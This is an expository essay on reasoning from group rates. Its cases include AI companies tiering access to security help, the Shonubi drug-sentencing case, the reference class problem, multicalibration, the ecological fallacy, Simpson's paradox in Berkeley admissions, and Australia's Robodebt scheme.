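A company can divide the senders into groups instead of choosing one policy for everybody. Suppose a million people want help with a risky task, such as finding weaknesses in a computer system. Of these, 20,000 are security professionals, who would each gain 20 units of benefit from an answer. Everyone else would gain one unit. One hundred people would misuse the answer, each doing 50,000 units of harm, and only one of them is a professional.

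| Policy | Benefit to harmless users | Harm from misuse | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer everyone | 1,380,000 | 5,000,000 | −3,620,000 |
| Answer professionals only | 400,000 | 50,000 | +350,000 |

The company should refuse if it has to treat everyone alike, but if it can verify which users are professionals, it can help them and refuse the others. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, since this policy would still be better than the alternatives with seven misusers among the 20,000. OpenAI introduced a scheme of this type in 2026, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified users more help with security work.

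As with trusted-traveller schemes at airports, the main danger is admitting the wrong people. An attacker might steal a verified account, and someone whose job has been verified may still intend harm. The scheme also excludes students, amateurs and others who have a good reason to ask but no employer to vouch for them. Some people will not want to give a chatbot company their identity documents, particularly if it might report them to the police.

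OpenAI also divides its users by age. It plans to give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Software estimates who is under 18, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. This spares most adults the stricter rules, but the risk of violence does not change sharply at 18. Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the attack, so by then a correct age check would have classified her as an adult.

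## A drug courier's sentence and the choice of reference class

A company that sorts its users by job or age has to decide how finely to divide them and which facts to use. An American court faced a similar decision when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian living in New Jersey, for smuggling heroin. The court knew how much he had carried on his last trip but not on seven earlier ones, and the length of his sentence depended on how it estimated those amounts.

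### Eight trips and one seizure

On 10 December 1991 a customs officer at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York became suspicious of Shonubi, who had flown from Lagos via Amsterdam. Over the next two days Shonubi passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His passport and work records showed that he had made eight trips to Nigeria in 15 months. He earned $12,000 a year as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and tickets for the trips would have cost at least $7,200. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, concluded that he had smuggled heroin on every trip, and the appeal court agreed.

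Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the sentence depended on the total weight of drugs, including drugs that were not part of the charges. Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, got 3,419 grams and imposed 151 months in prison. In 1993 the appeal court rejected this calculation because it wanted "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or testimony.

In *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein (1995) reports that the government's statistician, David Boyum, obtained customs data on 117 Nigerians arrested at the same airport during the same 15 months after swallowing heroin. Their loads ranged from 42 to 1,225 grams and averaged 432. Boyum had a computer pick seven of the loads at random and add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. The total was above 2,090 grams in 99% of the simulations.

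Michael Finkelstein, the defence expert, objected that the data showed how loads vary between couriers, not how one courier's load varies from trip to trip. A beginner might carry less. Two experts appointed by the court, David Schum and Peter Tillers, agreed. Schum spent three hours filling 103 balloons with powdered sugar and concluded that hardly anybody could swallow so many at the first attempt. The experts' assumptions led to very different totals:

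| Assumption about the seven earlier trips | Total for all eight trips | Offence level |
|---|---|---|
| Same load as on the last trip | 3,419 g | 34 |
| 300 g each time | 2,527 g | 32 |
| Seven random couriers' loads (99% chance of at least this much) | 2,518 g | 32 |
| Loads rising steadily from a very small first one | 1,930 g | 32 |
| Loads rising more slowly | 1,479 g | 32 |
| Earlier trips not counted | 427 g | 28 |

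Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. The appeal court had told him to add two levels because Shonubi had lied under oath. This brought the offence level back to 34, and Weinstein again imposed 151 months.

Boyum's simulation treated Shonubi's seven trips as though seven different couriers had made them, so heavy and light loads tended to cancel out in the total. If each courier has a usual load, a light carrier's trips are all light, and the totals vary more than two and a half times as much. Roy Meadow made the same assumption of independence when he squared the risk of one cot death to get the risk of two in the same family.

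The assumption matters less here. The total reaches 1,000 grams if the seven earlier loads averaged just 82 grams, less than a fifth of the last one, and only one of the 117 couriers had carried under 100 grams. The defence also argued that officers are more likely to catch people with large loads. If the chance of being caught were proportional to the load, the average load across all trips would be about 350 grams, and Shonubi's total would be about 2,900 grams. That would contradict the first estimate of over 3,000 grams but fit the finding of 1,000 to 3,000.

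### Evidence about other people

The appeal court still rejected the estimate. *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997) accepts that the records of other couriers "arguably provided some basis for an estimate" but holds that specific evidence must concern what Shonubi himself had carried. The guidelines punished drugs outside the charges as severely as drugs proved at trial. No state's guidelines did this, and the judges thought such severity called for a stricter kind of proof.

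Weinstein had pointed out that even the 427.4 grams was an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in four of the 103 balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Newman replied that Shonubi had not objected to that estimate, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that the balloons were his own. Finkelstein's better answer was that the chemist picked the four balloons at random, so they probably resembled the rest, but customs officers do not catch couriers at random.

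The ruling reduced the sentence to 97 months. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein (1997) imposed that sentence and called the result just, but wrote that nothing in the rules of evidence supported a special category of "specific evidence".

*The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) defends the requirement for evidence about the individual with a puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid, and the organisers issued no tickets. Each spectator has a 50.1% chance of having sneaked in, and a civil claim usually needs only to be more likely true than false. The organisers could therefore sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including 499 against people who had paid. Kotsoglou argues that the requirement respects personal autonomy, because people should answer for their own acts and not for those of a group.

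That is a good reason not to find someone liable merely for belonging to a group. It is less persuasive in Shonubi's case, because the courts had already concluded from evidence about him that he had smuggled on all eight trips. The data on other couriers served only to estimate how much he had carried. Sentencing him for 427 grams meant counting the earlier loads as zero, which was almost certainly wrong. The ruling makes sense as a limit on punishment, but it did not give a more accurate estimate of how much he smuggled.

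### Which group?

Anyone who uses other people's records has to choose which people to include. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician James Franklin (2010) asks why Shonubi should be compared with Nigerian couriers rather than with toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, who on average presumably smuggle no heroin.

The logician John Venn described this difficulty, now called the reference class problem, in the nineteenth century. He wrote that every person has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, an Englishman aged fifty with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. The death rates for Englishmen, for people of fifty and for people with consumption would all give different answers. Koehler raised a modern case when he objected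 that, in the taxi problem, cabs in night-time accidents may differ from cabs in general.

Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Shonubi, that might be Nigerian couriers caught at the same airport in the same period. There were 117 of them, so the standard error of their average load is only about 16 grams. Franklin adds that narrowing a class by another property helps only if that property is relevant, and there was no reason to think that a courier's day job affected how much he could swallow.

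Reichenbach's rule doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Franklin repeats an old example about a man called Jones, a Texan and a philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers, the rule doesn't determine which percentage to use for Jones.

Overlapping classes can sometimes together settle a question that none could settle alone. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss another version of the rodeo, in which only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten former boy scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only spectator who is both. Roth and Tolbert present the two classes as giving conflicting probabilities for him, but their figures imply that he paid. Only one of the ten people who paid was not a scout, so at least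 one of the two Canadians who paid was. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so he must have paid.

Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter standard than Reichenbach's. He wanted the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no relevant property divides it into parts with different rates. The pooling error cannot occur in such a class, because all its relevant subgroups have the same rate. But Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can confirm from finite data that a class is homogeneous, since the condition covers every possible way of dividing it.

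Dividing the population into ever smaller classes can't produce certainty either. Kotsoglou explains that the process ends in a class with one member. Its rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until the event has either happened or not.

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every account of probability faces this problem, though philosophers had often treated it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency in a class. Those who define probability by the strength of the evidence have to say which evidence, and those who define it by the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome have to say which features belong to the set-up. People who treat probability as a personal degree of belief face the problem too, unless they allow any consistent set of beliefs, in which case their theory gives no guidance. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to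 some description of the case. On this view, there is one probability that Shonubi carried more than 1,000 grams given that he was a Nigerian courier and another given that he was a Nigerian courier on his first trip, and neither is the single correct figure.

### Letting the data choose

Lawyers will propose whichever reference class suits their client. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill. She wants to show that the spill greatly increased her risk, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company responsible points out that she smokes, which would place her in a class with a higher risk of cancer even without the spill.

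Cheng argues that choosing a class is the same task as choosing a statistical model. A model with too few details misses real patterns, while one with too many fits the accidents of the data and predicts new cases badly, which statisticians call overfitting. They have formulas for balancing the two. Franklin reports that Cheng recommends the Akaike information criterion or something similar:

score = 2 × number of rates estimated − 2 × ln(probability of the data under those rates)

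The lowest score is best. Suppose that ten of 200 women develop cancer and that half of the 200 own a blue handbag. If four of the cancers are among the handbag owners and six among the others, using a separate rate for each group scores 83.0, while using a single rate of 5% scores 81.4. The small improvement in fit does not justify the extra rate, so the court should ignore handbags. If the women are instead divided into 100 smokers and 100 non-smokers, and nine of the ten cancers are among the smokers, separate rates score 75.7, so the court should use the smokers' rate of 9%.

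This works only if the records include the property in question. Boyum's data included each courier's name, age and sex, so the court could have tested whether age affected the load. The data did not include the number of earlier trips, which Finkelstein and the court's experts wanted to know. Cheng also admits that nobody knows how to find the best class. He thinks courts don't need to find it because they only have to decide which side's class is better, but if both classes are bad, the better one can still give a bad estimate.

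Franklin prefers the simpler method of finding out which properties are correlated with the outcome, then using the people who share all of those properties with the individual as the reference class. If there are too few such people, the problem of Jones the Texan philosopher returns, and Franklin accepts that it is unsolved.

Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, conclude that mathematical models are of limited use in explaining the value of legal evidence. A reply, *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), accepts that the reference class problem arises everywhere but argues that formal analysis is still possible because it does not need a uniquely correct class. The reply seems right, since a court can try several reasonable classes and see whether the decision changes. In Shonubi's case, the total was above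 1,000 grams under all the experts' assumptions about the earlier loads, so the choice between them mattered much less than whether the law allowed such estimates.

### One offender in a group of 20

Dividing a population more finely makes the members of each group more alike, but it also leaves fewer people from whom to estimate each rate. Suppose 1% of a population are offenders and one group of 20 contains one offender. That group's raw rate is 5%, but a group of 20 with only average risk has an 18% chance of containing at least one offender. If an official divides 20,000 people who all have the same 1% risk into 1,000 groups of 20, about 180 groups will look at least five times as dangerous as average and about 820 will look perfectly safe.

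Statisticians deal with this by partial pooling, which combines a group's own record with the wider rate:

estimate = (events in the group + weight × wider rate) ÷ (size of the group + weight)

If the wider rate of 1% is given the weight of 200 observations, it adds two offenders to the group's one. The estimate is then (1 + 2) ÷ (20 + 200), or about 1.4%, which is above the wider rate but well below the group's raw rate of 5%. As a group grows, its own record matters more. With 100 offenders among 2,000 people, the raw rate is still 5%, but the same weight gives an estimate of 4.6%.

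The weight depends on how much the true rates differ between groups. If they hardly differ, a group's unusual record is probably luck, and the wider rate should have a large weight. If they differ a lot, the record is more informative. Under a standard model, in which the true rates follow a beta distribution,

weight = wider rate × (1 − wider rate) ÷ variance of the true rates − 1

For the group of 20, this gives:

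| Standard deviation of the groups' true rates | Weight of the wider rate | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | about 2,500 | 1.0% |
| 0.7 percentage points | about 200 | 1.4% |
| 3 percentage points | 10 | 3.7% |

Researchers can't observe the true rates directly, but with data on many groups they can estimate the variance of those rates. They calculate how much variance chance alone would produce in the raw rates and subtract it from the variance they observe. In small groups, chance accounts for most of the observed variance (about 91% with groups of 20 and a weight of 200), so a reliable estimate requires data on a great many groups. Without such data, the weight is a guess, as was the amount of variation between nurses in the reanalysis of Lucia de Berk's case.

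Partial pooling also requires choosing a wider population. If the 20 people all have previous convictions for the same offence, it makes more sense to combine their record with the records of other people who have such convictions than with everyone's. Choosing badly does less harm than relying entirely on one class, but the reference class problem remains.

The method would not have settled the argument about Shonubi either. His last load was 427 grams and the other couriers' average was 432, so any weighted average of the two gives about 3,000 grams for his seven earlier trips. Neither figure shows whether a courier's early loads resemble his later ones.

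### The dispute over violence-risk scales

Psychologists have had a similar argument about predicting who will commit violence. Scales such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and Static-99 score an offender on things like age and past offences, then place him in a category with a known rate of reoffending. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued in 2007 that one can learn almost nothing about an individual from these rates. They concluded that people should use the scales with great caution or not at all.

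Their argument used Wilson's formula, which gives a confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose 40 of the 100 men in a category reoffend. The formula gives a 95% interval of 31% to 50% for the category's rate. To get an interval for one man, Hart and colleagues kept the category's rate but set the sample size to one. The interval then becomes 4% to 92%, which is too wide to be useful.

Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid replied in 2015 that the argument was seriously mistaken and should play no part in the debate. They were right about the calculation. Wilson's formula measures how far a rate observed in a sample may be from the true rate. In a sample of one man, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, so the interval was based on a rate, 40%, that no one could observe. The same reasoning would make every medical risk estimate useless for patients, however many people the researchers had studied.

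The calculation also fails to separate uncertainty about a risk from uncertainty about what will happen. We can know that a fair coin has exactly a 50% chance of landing heads without being able to predict the next toss. Similarly, a man's risk of reoffending may be close to 40%, even though he will either reoffend or not.

Hart and colleagues were still right to worry about applying the category's rate to each man, because the category may be mixed. If half of the men have a 10% risk and the other half 70%, the average is 40%, but none of them has a 40% risk. The interval of 31% to 50% would not show this, and neither would the interval of 4% to 92%, which is the same whether the men's risks are identical or very different. Only more information about the men, such as whether they drink heavily, could show whether the category divides into groups with different rates.

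Until someone has that information, 40% is a reasonable probability for each man, just as the overall failure rate is for a student we know nothing else about. Whether it justifies keeping him in prison is a separate question.

### Being right on average in many groups at once

Computer scientists have developed a way to avoid choosing a single class for each person. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires a model's predictions to be right on average in every one of a large collection of groups. Roth and Tolbert define it as follows. Let S be a group and ε a small permitted error. The model passes for S if

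|average prediction in S − share of S with the outcome| ≤ ε

and it is multicalibrated if it passes for every group in the collection. The groups can overlap, and the model's own predictions can help to define them. For example, one group might be all women under thirty to whom the model gives a risk of 20%.

The test flagged 10,098 of the million people. A model that gives each of them a 1% chance of being an offender is right on average, but its estimate is far too low for group A, where 47% of those flagged are offenders, and slightly too high for group B, where 0.1% are. Multicalibration with a small enough ε would force the model to use the separate figures. It in effect tests for the pooling error, as long as someone has included A and B among the groups to check.

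The 2018 paper also showed how to correct a model that fails. The computer looks for a group in which the predictions are wrong on average, shifts them by the average error and repeats the search. Each shift reduces the mean squared error by μ × d², where μ is the group's share of the population and d is the average error. For the flagged people, correcting both groups reduces the mean squared error from 0.0097 to 0.0056. Because this error can never fall below zero, only a limited number of large corrections are possible.

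The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but much faster as the smallest group shrinks. Checking a thousand large groups is therefore easier than checking one tiny one, and a group of 20 people is as much of a problem as before.

Multicalibration doesn't solve the problem of Jones the Texan philosopher. A model can be right on average for Texans and for philosophers while giving almost any estimate for the few people who are both. Two multicalibrated models may therefore give different estimates for Jones.

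Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that such disagreements cannot remain widespread if there are enough data. Suppose one hospital model gives 1,000 patients an average readmission risk of 10% and another gives the same patients 30%. If 25% of them return to hospital, the first model is wrong by 15 percentage points and the second by five. The patients on whom the models disagree form a new group, and correcting the predictions for that group makes both models more accurate. Repeating this produces two models that nearly agree about nearly everybody. In one example, Roth and Tolbert estimate, ignoring the constants in their formula, that about 34,000 records would be enough for the models to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of people.

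This result is useful for hospital readmissions, which are common, but much less useful in a search for rare offenders. Only 1% of the million people belong to group A, so two models could agree about 95% of the population and still disagree about everyone in A. When the base rate is 0.01%, a difference of five percentage points is also 500 times the base rate. By the same formula, if the models started with a squared error of 0.1, agreement to within one percentage point on 99% of people would require about 9.5 million records.

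Researchers can check a model's predictions only against recorded outcomes. A model built from airport arrests could correctly predict the average load of arrested couriers for every age, sex and nationality. It could still be wrong about couriers who were not caught, and Shonubi was not caught on seven of his eight trips.

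## How the error differs from the ecological fallacy and other aggregation errors

Writers often use one name for different mistakes in reasoning from group figures. Base-rate neglect means leaving a group's rate out of the reasoning, while the pooling error means applying that rate, even if it is correct, to every member alike. The ecological fallacy means assuming that two characteristics vary together among individuals in the same way as they do across groups.

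### Foreign birth and illiteracy

The best-known example of the ecological fallacy uses the 1930 American census. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) compared birthplace and illiteracy among 97 million people aged ten and over. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, a correlation of +0.118. (Correlations run from −1 to +1, and a positive one means that two things tend to occur together.) But across the states, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526, and across nine larger regions it was −0.619. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than native-born people.

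The sign changes because immigrants tended to live in states where most natives could read. *Open data and ecological fallacy* gives figures from the same census for six western states. These figures cover only white residents aged ten and over, according to the eco documentation's description of the data set, *Foreign-born literacy in 1930*.

| | Foreign-born share | Illiterate among foreign-born | Illiterate among natives | Illiterate overall |
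|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 3.1% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Utah | 11.5% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Wyoming | 11.5% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Oregon | 13.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| California | 18.5% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Washington | 18.8% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

In every state except New Mexico, foreign-born residents were at least ten times as likely as natives to be illiterate. New Mexico had few immigrants and by far the most illiteracy, so the state percentages suggest that immigration and illiteracy rarely went together.

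### Within states and between states

Covariance measures how far two characteristics vary together, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and +1. When people live in different states, the covariance splits into two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within states + covariance of the state averages

If the six states had equal populations, the figures would be

0.00278 = 0.00384 − 0.00106

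The part within states is positive because immigrants were usually less literate than their native neighbours. The part between states is −0.00106, and it is negative because of New Mexico. A researcher with individual records can calculate the total, which corresponds to a correlation of +0.06, but state percentages alone give only the part between states, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.78. Leaving out New Mexico changes the state correlation to +0.71, so even its direction depends on which states the researcher includes.

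State or regional totals give very little information about how two traits overlap within each area. Robinson's figures for New England show 76,000 Black residents aged ten and over and 244,000 illiterate people of any race. About 4,000 people were in both groups, but from these totals alone, the number could be anything from zero to 76,000.

Robinson expressed the same split in correlations:

correlation across areas = k₁ × correlation among all individuals − k₂ × correlation within areas

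The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how much each characteristic varies from area to area. He argued that correlations across areas are usually larger than individual ones, because two characteristics are never more strongly related within areas than in the whole population. His immigration figures contradict that premise. The covariance between states was negative and the total positive, so the relation within states must have been stronger than the overall one. His main conclusion, that area correlations cannot replace individual ones, does not depend on the premise.

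Correlations across areas are often much larger, though. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine regions. A formula by Lupia and McCue, quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), helps to explain why. Suppose that a candidate wins a share p₁ of one group's votes and p₂ of everyone else's, in districts of equal size. The correlation across districts between the size of the group and the candidate's votes is

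(p₁ − p₂) ÷ √((p₁ − p₂)² + V)

where V is the variance in votes that group size does not explain, divided by the variance in group size. If the candidate wins 55% of the group and 45% of everyone else, and V is 0.0025, the correlation across districts is 0.89. Among individuals it would be only 0.10 if the group were half the population. Individual differences mostly cancel out in district totals, so a small difference between groups can look like an almost perfect relation.

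The psychologist Edward Thorndike warned against the ecological fallacy in 1939, but researchers still face the problem whenever they lack individual records. According to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026), it arises with votes, regional sales figures and health data grouped by census area to protect privacy.

The table of western states can also lead to a pooling error. In Washington, 0.8% of white residents were illiterate, but the rate was 2.9% among immigrants and 0.3% among natives. Giving each white resident a 0.8% chance of being illiterate would be right for the state as a whole but too low for immigrants and too high for natives. This error can be made with a single state's overall rate, and it involves no claim about how birthplace and illiteracy are related.

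### What Robinson left out

In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the 1930 census and argued that individual data can mislead too. They found that the racial and immigrant make-up of the states could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. The relation between race or birthplace and illiteracy weakened considerably once they accounted for the state where people lived. Illiteracy was higher in states with Jim Crow education laws, which required segregated schools, and the effect was strongest for Black people.

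Subramanian told Harvard Medical School that Robinson's calculations were "flawless" and that the problem was his conclusion. In 2011, however, Subramanian and two other researchers reported that Robinson had used some incorrect state figures and that the correlation of −0.526 should have been about −0.46, a change that does not remove the reversal.

Inferring individual relations from state percentages is still unsafe after the reanalysis. But the reanalysis shows that a national correlation among individuals can also mislead about particular states, because the relation differs between them. Among white residents in 1930, immigrants were slightly more literate than natives in New Mexico and far less literate in California. Assuming that the national correlation held in both states would be a mistake much like the pooling error, but with a relation in place of a rate.

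### Who got into Berkeley

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to the University of Toronto's *Confounding variables and Simpson’s paradox*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reports that researchers who investigated this apparent discrimination could not detect a bias towards men in any individual department.

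The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
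| Total | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four departments and slightly lower rates in two, but a much lower rate overall. About 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Each overall rate is an average of the departments' rates, and the women's average gives far more weight to departments that rejected most applicants.

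One way to correct for this is to weight each department's admission rates by its share of all 4,526 applicants, using the same weights for men and women. The University of Pennsylvania calculates that the overall rates would then be 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the women's advantage comes from department A. In the other five departments, the same method gives about 33% for both sexes.

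Simpson's paradox, strictly defined, is a relation that holds within every subgroup but disappears or reverses in the combined data. The six departments are only an approximate example, because men had higher admission rates in two of them. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* reports an overall odds ratio of 1.83 as meaning that men were almost twice as likely to get in, but they were only about 1.5 times as likely.

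A woman who read that Berkeley admitted 30% of female applicants and took this as her own chance would make the pooling error. Department A admitted 82% of the women who applied, and department F admitted 7%. She could make this mistake even if no men had applied. Simpson's paradox, by contrast, requires a comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, differences between subgroups cannot produce a reversal unless the things being compared also have different mixes of subgroups.

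People find such reversals hard to believe. The encyclopedia describes a survey in which Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked university students whether a difference that holds in both subgroups must also hold overall. Only 12% correctly said that it need not. The encyclopedia suggests that base-rate neglect may contribute, because people overlook differences in the make-up of the two groups being compared.

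### When to combine subgroups

Splitting a population further is not always the right response to a puzzling average. It depends on what caused what, and on the question.

The encyclopedia gives Edward Simpson's original medical example from 1951, with 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered, and so did half of the untreated ones. Among men, 61% recovered with treatment and 57% without, and among women the figures were 44% and 40%. Women made up a larger share of the treated patients than of the untreated ones, and they recovered less often than men with or without treatment. Treatment cannot change a patient's sex, so a doctor who wants to know whether it works should compare men with men and women with women.

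The opposite applies to an example about contraceptive pills and blood clots, where a researcher should keep pregnant and non-pregnant women together to find the pill's overall effect. The pill can cause clots through a chemical in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause clots too. Analyzing the two groups separately would leave out the protection that comes from avoiding pregnancy. The data could look exactly the same in both examples, so deciding whether to separate the groups requires some knowledge of the causes.

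At Berkeley, an applicant's sex may have influenced which department they chose, and the department then affected their chance of admission. Testing whether departments treated equally qualified men and women differently therefore requires comparing admission rates within departments. That comparison is still incomplete because the figures do not include qualifications. For example, the women who applied to department A may have been unusually strong candidates, and similar rates elsewhere could hide bias against better-qualified women. If the question is whether women had less access to graduate education at Berkeley, the overall rates matter too. The university might have provided too few places in the subjects that women wanted to study, which comparisons within departments would not reveal.

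### A year of income

The members of a group can be periods of time rather than people. Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Their entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records usually showed their income for a whole year. If someone did not explain an apparent mismatch, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

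Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She earns nothing during that time, so she correctly receives A$6,500. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would be entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, or A$1,300 over the 13 fortnights. Averaging her income therefore gives her a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

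A person's annual income and average fortnightly income can both be correct, but it is a mistake to assume that she earned the average in every fortnight. This is the pooling error applied to one person's 26 fortnights instead of a group of people. Robodebt could therefore produce a false debt from a person's own accurate records, whereas officials in the Dutch childcare scandal judged families by other clients of the same agency.

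Averaging does no harm when income is steady. But people often claim benefits because they have just lost a job or work irregular hours, so the assumption of steady income is especially likely to be wrong for them. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment if someone earned more while claiming than during the rest of the year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the government had no legal basis for raising debts in this way, and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow it. The scheme also left people to disprove the debts, sometimes by finding payslips several years old.

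### Wholes and parts

Aristotle described the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is also true of its parts. For example, a gang may be capable of robbing a bank although none of its members could do it alone. That capability is not an average, so knowing the rates in different parts of the gang would not correct the error.

The fallacy of division claims that a part must have the property of the whole. It can look the same as the pooling error when that property is a rate. But using a group's rate as the probability for one member is a judgement under uncertainty, and it can be reasonable when nobody can tell that member apart from the others, as when a pass rate is applied to a student about to sit an exam.

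The reverse mistake, reasoning from parts to whole, is the fallacy of composition. Someone might find that no member of the gang could rob a bank alone and wrongly conclude that the gang could not do it either. Researchers make a similar mistake when they assume that a relation between individuals also holds between groups, or when they ignore the effects of where people live. Subramanian and colleagues call this the individualistic fallacy, and others call it the atomistic fallacy.

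In the 1968 American presidential election, for example, the segregationist candidate George Wallace got little support from Black voters. But he won a larger share of the vote in areas with many Black residents, according to the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, quoted by Harvard Medical School. Firebaugh concluded that other voters must have been more likely to support Wallace when they lived in those areas.

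### One model for everyone

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag use the term "aggregation bias" for the problem of using a single machine learning model for groups that need different treatment. The same information can mean different things in different groups, and a model that doesn't account for this may work well only for the largest group, or for none.

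In research on the social media posts of young people involved with gangs in Chicago, people from the community could explain emojis and hashtags that general language software misinterpreted. Some phrases that looked aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. A model trained on everyone's posts might therefore misclassify these lyrics as threats, though a local reader would recognise them.

Suppose a phrase is a real threat in 5% of the posts containing it by most users but in only 0.1% of those by the rapper's fans, and each group writes half of these posts. A model that cannot distinguish the groups will learn a risk of about 2.6%, which is roughly half the true figure for most users and 26 times that for the fans.

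Aggregation bias comes closest to the pooling error, and the two are hard to separate in this example. The main difference is that aggregation bias is a flaw in a model, whereas a person can make the pooling error with any rate. An official with accurate figures for each group would still make the pooling error by applying the average to everyone. A developer can sometimes remove aggregation bias by letting the model use information about the group, but this raises questions of fairness if the group is a race or nationality.

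### Where the names overlap

Some researchers use "aggregation bias" as another name for the ecological fallacy, as *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* notes. The term "ecological fallacy" also has several meanings. Robinson compared the correlation across groups with the correlation among individuals, but *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* defines the fallacy as a difference between the relation across groups and the true causal relation among individuals. Under that definition, a correlation that is the same at both levels could still mislead if it doesn't reflect a causal relation.

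Some writers use the term still more broadly. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* objects that the term has become shorthand for any doubt about measures based on where people live. Many medical papers list the ecological fallacy among their limitations even when they have data on individual patients and use multilevel models, which estimate the effects of people and places together. Other writers apply the term to the fallacy of division, or to judging one person by a neighbourhood's crime rate. The crime-rate judgment is a pooling error if better information about the person is available, because it uses a single rate and makes no claim about how two characteristics are related.

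People can make more than one error with the same figures. Suppose that a police force buys face-matching software that wrongly matches 8% of people in one group and 0.8% of people in another. A second force has worse software, with rates of 10% and 1%. Half of the first force's searches are for people in the first group, compared with a tenth of the second force's, so the overall rates are 4.4% for the better software and 1.9% for the worse. Choosing the software with the lower overall rate would be the kind of mistake that Simpson's paradox encourages. Telling everyone that their risk of a false match is 1.9% would be a pooling error. Trusting almost every match without considering how few of the people searched for are in the database would be base-rate neglect.

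Each error involves a different step from what someone knows to what they infer:

| Error | What someone knows | What they infer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | Evidence about one case | The probability for that case | They give too little weight to how common the property is |
| Pooling error | The rate for a mixed group | The same rate for every member | Members differ, and information that would separate them is available |
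| Ecological fallacy | A relation between group averages | The same relation among individuals | The relation within groups may be different |
| Misreading Simpson's paradox | Overall rates or subgroup rates | A cause, such as discrimination | The comparison does not fit the causal question |
| Averaging over time | A total for a long period | The same amount in each short period | The amount varied |
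| Fallacy of division | A property of a whole | The same property in each part | The parts may not have it |
| Individualistic fallacy | A relation among individuals | The same relation between groups | Local conditions also matter |
| Aggregation bias in machine learning | Data from several groups | One model for all of them | The same information means different things in different groups |
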